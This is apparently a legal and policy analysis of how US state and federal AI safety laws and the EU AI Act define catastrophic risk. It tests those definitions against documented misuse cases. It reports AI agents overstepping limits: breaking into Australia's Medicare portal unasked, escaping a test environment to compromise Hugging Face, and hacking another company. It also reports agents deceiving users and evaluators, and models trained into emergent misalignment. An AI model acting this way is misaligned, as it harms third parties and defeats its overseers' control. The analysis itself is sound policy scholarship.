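The "critical safety incidents" that developers must report under the state acts are of four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

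Only the second kind requires harm on a catastrophic scale. Stolen weights or loss of control must be reported if a single person is injured, and deception can be reportable even if it hurts no one. The reporting duty therefore already covers incidents with far fewer than 50 casualties, but unevenly. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control and injured one person, but not one that stole $180 million on a criminal's instructions, unless the theft fit one of the other descriptions.

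The California amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, unauthorized access to weights and loss of control both count even if no harm follows. The June draft also had no harm requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it left out deception, which the July bill includes.

### Five cases

The following examples illustrate the differences. In each, a frontier model contributes materially to the harm and its developer could have foreseen the risk. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.

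| Case | Under the three state acts | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent defrauds 200,000 people of $6,000 each ($1.2 billion) | Catastrophic, if the whole scheme is one incident | Catastrophic, if the whole scheme is one incident |
| The same scheme reaches 30,000 people ($180 million) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 40 unrelated scams take $30 million each ($1.2 billion) | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
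| A human directs the $1.2 billion scheme | Not catastrophic | Probably not catastrophic |
| Ransomware seriously injures 51 hospital patients | Catastrophic if the agent acted unsupervised | Also possibly catastrophic if a human ran the attack |

The $1.2 billion scheme qualifies only if it is a single incident, and a developer could argue that it was 200,000 separate thefts of $6,000 each. One agent carrying out one plan should probably be read as one incident. If each victim were a separate incident, theft by false pretense would count only when a single victim, such as a bank or a government, lost more than a billion dollars. California's legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally, which supports the single-incident reading.

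The $180 million scheme falls below the catastrophic-risk threshold, although it involves the same agent, lies and missing safeguard as the larger one. The smaller scheme could still be good evidence of a catastrophic risk. If the agent stopped at 30,000 victims only because its operator ran out of computing power, its developer could foresee that someone with more computing power would reach 200,000. The developer would then have to address that possibility in its framework, even though the theft was too small to report as a catastrophe.

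The 40 unrelated scams cost the public exactly as much as the first scheme, but they fail the single-incident test even if no human supervised any of them. They would fail it even if they all exploited the same gap in the model's refusal training, so that the developer had made one mistake and one repair would have stopped all 40. The definition requires an incident in which the model does something, and a gap in its training is not such an incident. The June draft did not include the single-incident test, so a regulator could have argued under that draft for adding the losses together.

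The exclusion of the human-directed scheme is the oddest result, because the same scheme would count if no person directed it. The rule has some logic, since police can arrest the person in charge and ordinary fraud law can deter them. But the weapons route covers a terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon, even though police can arrest terrorists and criminal law can deter them equally well.

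Many cases fall between full supervision and none. Someone might start the agent on Monday and check the proceeds on Friday. It is unclear whether that is "meaningful" oversight, and the answer would determine whether a billion-dollar fraud counted as a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would cover the human-directed scheme only if a tool the model helped build counted as a cyber weapon, which seems a strained reading for ordinary deception.

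Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. If an unsupervised agent used it on a hospital, the attack would be both a cyberattack and extortion, and 51 serious injuries would be just enough to meet the casualty threshold. Lawyers would then argue about whether the delay in treatment or the illness hurt each patient. If the agent had attacked five hospitals and injured about ten patients in each, they would also argue about the number of incidents. If a criminal gang directed the attack, it would fall outside the state acts, but the federal bill could still cover it if the model had given the gang ransomware help that was not publicly available.

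### A degree of harm or a kind of harm

These cases support an objection to reserving catastrophic risk for federal regulation. A judge can usually recognize radiation at any dose, whereas catastrophic risk is largely a matter of how much harm could occur. A court held New York's discharge ban at Indian Point preempted even though the doses were tiny. But if the federal government had exclusive authority over the $1.2 billion fraud, any state rule about safeguards against the $180 million fraud would also affect the larger one.

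The usual reply is that laws often draw lines by amount, and that a threshold can sort most cases correctly even if it is arbitrary for cases close to it. Nuclear law lets states regulate some nuclear materials only in small quantities. A federal court can hear an ordinary state-law dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Few people think that rule is incoherent because a claim for $74,999 resembles one for $75,001.

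The reply is correct that a difference of degree does not by itself make a legal category unworkable. But those thresholds depend on something that an official can measure or a party can state when the decision has to be made. A regulator can weigh nuclear material before deciding who will license it, and a plaintiff has to say how much money is in dispute. The $75,000 rule also lets state courts hear the larger cases. A preemption rule based on catastrophic risk would have to exclude the states because of a forecast.

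The objection is also too broad, because the three routes differ in how much they depend on the size requirement. If Congress removed that requirement, a model that helped someone make a nerve agent would still look like a weapons problem, even if only three people died. A model that escaped its developer's control would still have failed in a recognizable way, even if it did little damage. But the crime route would cover every theft, assault or cyberattack that a model committed unsupervised, and states have always prosecuted theft and assault.

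Weapons assistance and loss of control therefore come fairly close to being kinds of risk, and they would make a more stable subject for federal law than the crime route. Congress could limit exclusive federal authority to those two. But the states would then keep some authority over the largest autonomous cyberattacks, which many people would consider an obvious federal responsibility.

### What a regulator can know before release

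A regulator can usually find out whether a developer and its model are covered, since that depends on computing power and money. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's coverage definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can check.

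It is much harder to tell whether a particular risk counts as catastrophic. A test before release might show that a model can run a convincing scam for a week without help, but not whether the scam would eventually take $180 million or $1.2 billion. That depends on how many copies criminals run, how quickly banks block the payments and whether anyone is supervising. Weapons risks are easier to classify. If a model can give expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, a regulator does not need a precise casualty estimate to conclude that more than 50 people could be hurt.

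The state acts mostly avoid the problem by letting large developers set their own thresholds. A developer that is too cautious about fraud mainly ends up assessing and publishing more than it had to. An error would be more serious under a preemption rule, because a court might strike down a state fraud law based on the same guess.

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each.

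An assessor would therefore have to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the value of everything useful the model does, from writing software to helping doctors. For nuclear plants, the NRC judges only safety and leaves the economics to the states. The bill's federal AI standard would combine both judgments in one test, so it would separate safety from economics less well than nuclear law does.

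The size of a forecast harm could also decide whether the government may act. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the developer could seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer whose model was about to run a scam could argue that the losses would probably stop at $800 million, but it would be harder to make that argument about a pathogen.

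### Where the European Union draws the boundary

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models through a different category, "systemic risk". The annotated text of *Article 51* defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market. The definition includes no casualty or damage figure. The effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model.

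The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below that level, which gives it a way to cover the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom. The Commission can also amend the thresholds as the technology changes. A recital to the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks.

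A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that developers must always consider:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

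Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using a long list of examples that includes threats to privacy, economic security, mental health and democratic processes.

Some of the five cases would be classified differently under this approach. The cyberattack category includes making attacks easier for "malicious actors", so ransomware run by a human gang could qualify if the model made such attacks possible on a large scale. The human-directed fraud might count as harmful manipulation, which covers deception and personalized targeting, although the drafters seem to have had politics in mind more than theft. The definition has no single-incident rule, so a developer could not dismiss the 40 scams just because they were unrelated. Reporting also starts at a much lower level of harm. According to CSIS, the Code calls for developers to report one person's death within ten days.

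This breadth causes fewer problems in a rule about what developers must assess than it would in a rule about which state laws federal law overrides. If Congress made the EU's category an exclusively federal field, states could lose authority over discrimination, privacy and other harms they now regulate. The American definition excludes most of those subjects, but it covers only some fraud and hacking, depending on the size of the harm and whether a human supervised the model.

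The EU's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is another possible way to draw the line. The experts who led the chapter's drafting read the requirement as limiting the rules to dangers that arise at the frontier of model capabilities. They had assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

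Drawing the boundary around risks specific to frontier models avoids having to predict whether a fraud will pass $1 billion, but the boundary moves as the technology spreads. A scam that people can run only with the most advanced models today may be possible with a cheap model in two years, and it would then fall outside the boundary, however much money people lost. This may be a sensible way for one regulator to set priorities, but it would be an awkward way to divide authority between governments, because authority over the same scam would pass from Washington to the states once people could run it with cheaper models.

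## Where catastrophic risk overlaps with fraud and cybersecurity

The fraud and ransomware cases above are hypothetical, but AI developers have now published enough about real misuse to test the two claims behind them. The first is that the same capabilities produce both small and catastrophic harms, and the second is that the same safeguards reduce both. If both claims are true, a federal law that took exclusive control of catastrophic risk would also remove much of the states' power to address ordinary fraud and hacking.

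Small and catastrophic frauds can require the same skills but different safeguards. A scammer might need the same skills to steal a thousand dollars as to steal a billion, yet banks could prevent the larger theft with transfer limits that do nothing for victims of the smaller one. Overlap in safeguards matters more than overlap in skills for dividing authority between governments, because statutes regulate what developers do rather than what models can do.

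### Misuse that developers have documented

Most public evidence about misuse comes from the companies whose models criminals used. Each company sees only its own customers and decides which cases to publish, so the published cases are better evidence of what criminals can do with these models than of how often they do it.

The cases from 2025 mostly involved familiar crimes. In August, Anthropic described criminals who had used its Claude models to steal data and write extortion demands. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes*, they targeted 17 organizations in a month, including some in health care and government, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, translation and impersonation. IT Brew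 (2025) reported the same month that OpenAI had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to create new offensive capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) still included romance scams.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more ambitious intrusions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In another of their thefts, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A lone activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models.

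The same report describes a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, whose customers believed they were talking only to people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio added roughly one real person for every three personas, so someone could appear on a video call if a customer became suspicious.

Prosecutors could treat most of these cases as ordinary extortion, fraud or computer intrusion. The crime route in the state AI acts may not cover the intrusions, because it applies only where there is no meaningful human oversight. Anthropic found that people generally chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while agents did much of the work in between. A court could reasonably find that this was meaningful oversight, or that 34 hours of mostly automated theft involved too little supervision to count.

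A theft of airline passenger records could also fall far short of the required $1 billion in damage or loss, even if it exposed tens of millions of people. The airline still has its records after someone copies them, so it may not have lost any property in the sense the acts use.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, although nobody had told it to. The agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from one government body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally builds into its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

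OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister saying something similar.

The agent's conduct fits the crime route in the state acts fairly well, since nobody seems to have been supervising the attack. But the breach caused no injury and no known loss of property, so it was far from a catastrophe. It would probably not be a reportable safety incident under the state acts either, because nobody was hurt and the published account does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for loss of control, so if the bill were law, a developer might have to report a breach like this to the federal government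 but not to California.

The breach is still decent evidence of a catastrophic risk, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal to finish a research task might also break into a system that keeps hospital patients alive.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12 but did not notify the agency that runs Medicare until September 10, when it wrote to an inbox for tips from the public. Those 29 days are almost twice California's 15-day reporting deadline, which would have applied only if the breach was reportable.

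Ordinary computer crime law is also awkward to apply to this case, because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how criminal and privacy law might apply to such intrusions. One of its examples is another OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The table classifies the main incidents, along with an espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to Russia.

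| Incident | Known scale | Human role | Likely legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | 17 organizations in a month; some demands above $500,000 | Criminals directed it | Ordinary extortion |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | More than a terabyte from one victim | People set the goals; agents did much of the work | Extortion and intrusion; the crime route is arguable, but no known loss near $1 billion |
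| Dating apps, 2026 | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | A studio designed the apps; the personas ran autonomously | Consumer fraud |
| Suspected Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 organizations; over 300,000 identity records from one victim | Operators directed it | Espionage, mainly a matter for national governments |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | No known access to personal information | Nobody ordered the intrusion | Unsupervised cyberattack without catastrophic harm |

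### Fraud losses and the billion-dollar threshold

Annual fraud losses far exceed the $1 billion threshold in the AI statutes, but they come from a very large number of separate crimes. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), people reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 26 percent from the year before. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that total.

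Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.6 billion, according to IC3's brochure on the ten costliest crimes. Victims filed 72,984 complaints about it, with an average loss of about $118,000 per complaint. At that average, a single scheme would need about 8,500 victims to reach $1 billion.

The center also counted 22,364 complaints connected to AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts the losses at $893 million and calls that figure a minimum. Even if a single agent had committed all of those crimes as part of one plan, the reported losses would have been $107 million below the threshold.

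The average loss in those complaints was about $40,000, so 25,000 such victims would lose $1 billion in total. The dating apps reached at least that many people in two weeks. Their customers mostly paid for messages with in-app coins and probably lost much less than $40,000 each, but the comparison suggests that finding enough people to talk to is no longer the main obstacle to a billion-dollar scam. The scammer would still have to persuade those people to send large sums and get the money past the banks.

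A line drawn at $1 billion would therefore leave almost all present-day fraud to the states.

### Mythos and the skills behind hacking

The claim about shared capabilities is easiest to defend for hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general coding ability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of the main reasons for restricting access was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

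*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

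The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is better evidence of the danger to small, poorly protected organizations than to well-defended ones. In AISI's initial tests, the model also failed to finish a simulation of industrial equipment. AISI has since reported that the April version of Mythos Preview completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

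Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks from known flaws. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but earlier models may have already found most of curl's flaws.

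This evidence supports the first claim, with a qualification. Breaking into a dentist's billing system takes much the same skills as breaking into a regional hospital network, and the size of the harm depends largely on the target and its defenses. A long attack on a well-defended target takes more skill and persistence, and developers can test models for these abilities. But the criminals in Anthropic's report reached tens of millions of records with less capable models, so criminals could still cause large-scale harm even if the most capable models were restricted.

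Fraud needs even less specialized ability. An AI persona that can keep up a friendly conversation can do so with 50 people or 50,000, and a sales assistant needs the same conversational skill.

Biology is different because expertise in making a virus more transmissible has little use in theft or in most other crimes that states prosecute. That expertise does overlap with vaccine research, which makes it difficult to stop weapons work without obstructing medicine. The overlap is a smaller problem for dividing authority between governments, because a state trying to protect consumers from scams has no reason to regulate the information a model provides about viruses.

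### Which safeguards are specific to one hazard

Safeguards are usually partly general and partly specific. The table separates those parts for five common ones.

| Safeguard | What different hazards share | What is specific to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's general tendency to decline harmful requests | Examples of particular requests to decline |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The software that screens traffic | The material each filter blocks |
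| Account checks | Proof of who the customer is | Extra checks for access to a risky capability |
| Monitoring | Stored records and investigators | Signs that point to a particular kind of misuse |
| Incident reporting | The work of finding and investigating incidents | The incidents that the law requires developers to report |

Refusal training works best when a request is openly harmful. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user seeking help with malware and phishing. The safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In the dating-app case, the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. Fraud is especially hard to prevent with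 refusals because honest businesses also want friendly, persuasive messages.

Filters can be much more specific. Anthropic uses a classifier, a separate program trained to recognize certain content, to block dangerous biology. In May 2026, the classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, used only Anthropic's weakest class of models because the stronger ones had the classifier. Anthropic estimated that the weakest models gave mainly clerical help. Neither result depended on any safeguard against scams.

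The biology classifier is also deliberately narrow. It is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so it did little to impede two other researchers working on new toxins that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone cannot allow the beneficial research while blocking the harmful research, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have approved.

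Account checks are the least specific to one kind of harm. The dating-app studio, the virus researchers and several Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities all concealed their identities or locations, often through resellers. A state anti-fraud law that required developers to identify their customers could therefore also expose someone working on a pathogen. But either kind of user could evade the check with stolen access keys, as the activist who attacked political organizations did for a month using keys stolen from legitimate customers.

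Monitoring can reveal misuse that is not visible in a single conversation. The deception in the dating apps was clear only from the whole operation. Investigators looking for weapons work face the same problem, and both kinds of investigation need the developer to keep records of what users do. Some of the virus researchers used a service that kept no such records. Detecting misuse also does not always end it, since the operator of the researchers' platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban.

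Only the last step of incident reporting is specific to a hazard. A statute can require reports about biological weapons and not about scams, but the developer has to find incidents before it can sort them by type. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of runs in which it had trained or tested agents. A review on that scale could find fraud, hacking and loss of control, no matter which government required it.

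The second claim is largely true of account checks and monitoring but much less true of filters. If Congress reserved only biology filters for the federal government, it would displace very little ordinary state law, but if it reserved every safeguard that reduces catastrophic risk, states could lose the power to require identity checks and record-keeping to prevent fraud.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

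The best experimental support for separability comes from filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing text related to biological threats. They used a keyword search to flag documents with suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, a little over 8 percent of the main training set. In the looser version, during the final phase of training, they kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

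The researchers then tested the models on biology questions used as a safer substitute for questions about weapons. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent decline on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

Filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, and earlier protections often failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (small pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers. Protections the researchers added after the original training were far less durable, and even training on unrelated, harmless text quickly weakened them.

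The models were small and weaker than other open models of similar size, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. All of the researchers' defenses failed when they both trained the models further and supplied the information directly.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the main finding. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other protections. It also describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model, so the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep it for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar division between versions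 for the public and for trusted users, but warns that filters are hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

Knowledge of hacking is harder to filter out of training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers careful selection of training data an effective way to limit knowledge of both biological and cyber attacks. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. This doubt seems justified, because a model that was excellent at programming might work out much of what a developer had removed about malware, and developers don't want to sell models that program badly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also uses coding to illustrate the trade-off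 between safety and usefulness.

Fraud requires even less specialized knowledge that could be filtered out of training data, since a scammer mostly needs a model that writes well and is willing to lie. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on propensities such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Earlier experiments filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

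### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments count against separability, because they show that training on one subject can change how a model behaves on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

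The broader misbehavior did not appear in a comparison where users asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from the deception in the original examples rather than from the flawed code itself.

Later work found the same effect with subjects closer to ordinary consumer protection. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it by training much smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

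These results matter most for loss of control. It is a fairly distinct legal category, but developers may not be able to prevent it with separate safeguards, because training on finance or medicine can affect a model's willingness to deceive people. A state rule about the financial advice in a model's training data might therefore affect a risk that Congress had reserved for the federal government.

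The experiments do not show that every narrow rule would have such an effect. The researchers trained the models to behave badly, whereas a state would normally require them to behave better. Both governments would presumably welcome a rule that made a model more honest about investments and less likely to deceive its developer. But New York's discharge ban failed the *English* test whether or not it made anyone less safe. If Congress or the courts applied the same test to AI, good side effects might not save a state law.

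### How separability varies by hazard

Biological weapons are the easiest of these hazards to isolate. Developers can filter the relevant knowledge out of training data, block related requests and limit access to approved researchers without doing much about fraud. Some of these measures may become harder as models improve. Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if those answers contain little about either subject, so general reasoning ability may make up for some missing facts. Even so, a federal rule about biology filters would rarely conflict with a state rule about scams.

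Cyberattacks are an intermediate case. Developers can build safeguards specifically against hacking, and Anthropic reports that these helped when the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model. Zhipu gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. But a safeguard that blocks help with an intrusion usually cannot distinguish an attack on a small clinic from one on a power grid. Congress could therefore more easily reserve to the federal government the regulation of developers' safeguards against all hacking than of those against only catastrophic hacking, but this would displace state rules meant to protect small businesses from ransomware.

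Fraud is the hardest area to divide, because catastrophic fraud has almost no safeguards of its own. A developer could watch for unusually large operations, but it would use the same records and account checks that it uses against small ones. If Congress left fraud out of the federal field altogether, the state could keep the parts of the imagined scam law on refusing to impersonate banks. The monitoring requirement could still be challenged, because the same records help developers detect weapons work. A judge applying the *English* test would have to decide whether a state rule on keeping those records was more like a minimum wage law or New York's discharge ban.

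## Where catastrophic risk overlaps with consumer and labor law

State rules on identity checks and record-keeping affect catastrophic risk because developers use the same safeguards against scams and weapons development. Consumer and labor law affect it less obviously, by governing what a company tells its customers and how it treats its workers. Either can change how carefully the company builds and guards a model.

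### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI after several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed that the inquiry concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

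The FTC has a general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, though it has no AI safety statute to enforce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither definition includes a casualty threshold, so the FTC can investigate an incident without deciding whether it was nearly a catastrophe. The unfairness test also compares injuries with benefits, much as the FRONTIER Act would have assessors compare a model's catastrophic risk with its usefulness.

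A rule against deception can apply to a company's safety practices as well as its advertising. The FTC expects companies to have evidence for their factual claims, so a developer that calls its model safe may have to show how it tested the model. The agency has often accused companies of overstating how well they protect customers' data, and many of the resulting settlements required a security program and regular outside assessments for as long as 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require assessments like the annual audits that Illinois requires.

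Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The company was pitching a share offering to investors at the time, and companies doing so tend to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of what the FTC intends.

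The FTC is a federal agency, so its inquiry creates no conflict between governments. But every state has its own consumer protection statute, many modeled on the FTC Act, and state attorneys general have begun to use these statutes in the same way.

### State consumer suits

By mid-October eight states were suing OpenAI under their consumer laws, and seven of them had filed on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas. Many of their claims allege ordinary consumer harm. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to kill themselves and preyed on teenagers. The states also accused OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. In its complaint, Idaho blames the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

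The states connect these subjects by arguing that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, while undermining safety to make money. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It also said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident, in which one of its agents hacked another AI company.

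The claims about agents fit consumer law less well than the claims about children. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal agent that nobody had bought, and the people harmed by such a break-in may not be OpenAI's customers. A deception claim requires that the company misled someone, so the states have to argue that people chose ChatGPT partly because they trusted OpenAI's testing. That is believable for a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, but most customers probably never thought about how OpenAI tests agents it has not released.

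The remedies matter more than the allegations in deciding whether catastrophic-risk safety can be separated from other regulation. Florida, the first state to sue, accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Among other things, Florida wants a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could obey that part of an order by changing its marketing without changing the model. The eight states also want court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), and those would change the product.

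Consumer suits can lead companies to change the safety features of their products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state. If Congress gave the federal government exclusive authority over frontier safety, OpenAI would argue that state courts could no longer order such changes to a frontier model, at least where the order concerned rogue agents.

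### Bans on false statements about risk

SB 53 has its own deception rule. In AGORA's copy of the act, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its published framework. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists this exemption among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. General deception law is often stricter. For example, the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead.

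Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, although its own tests showed that it can. California's attorney general could sue under SB 53, and probably also under the state's older laws on deceptive business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The older laws protect customers and the public from misleading sales claims. SB 53 also bans false claims in technical documents that only regulators and researchers read, including claims about models that the company uses only internally.

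If Congress displaced only SB 53's ban, the state could still bring much of the same case under its older laws. If it displaced those laws too, a state might lose one of its most traditional powers, which is to act against a company that lied to the state's residents about a product.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008). A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. Smokers in Maine sued under the state's deceptive practices law, claiming the company had misrepresented "light" cigarettes as less harmful. The Court let the suit proceed because Maine's law imposed a general duty not to deceive, even though the alleged deception was about health. If Congress used similar wording for AI, a court following *Altria* would probably let a state enforce a general consumer statute but not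 SB 53's ban, which is expressly about catastrophic risk, even though both laws can prohibit the same statement.

### Employees who report danger

Whistleblower protection is employment law with a safety purpose. A company's own staff may be the only people who know that a model is dangerous, and they are less likely to tell anyone if they expect to lose their jobs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, treats whistleblower protection as a key way to make developers more transparent. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, has a similar aim. One of the five, Chris Coons, called it a way of learning when AI "poses a substantial danger" (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

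SB 53 and the federal bill protect different people and different reports.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
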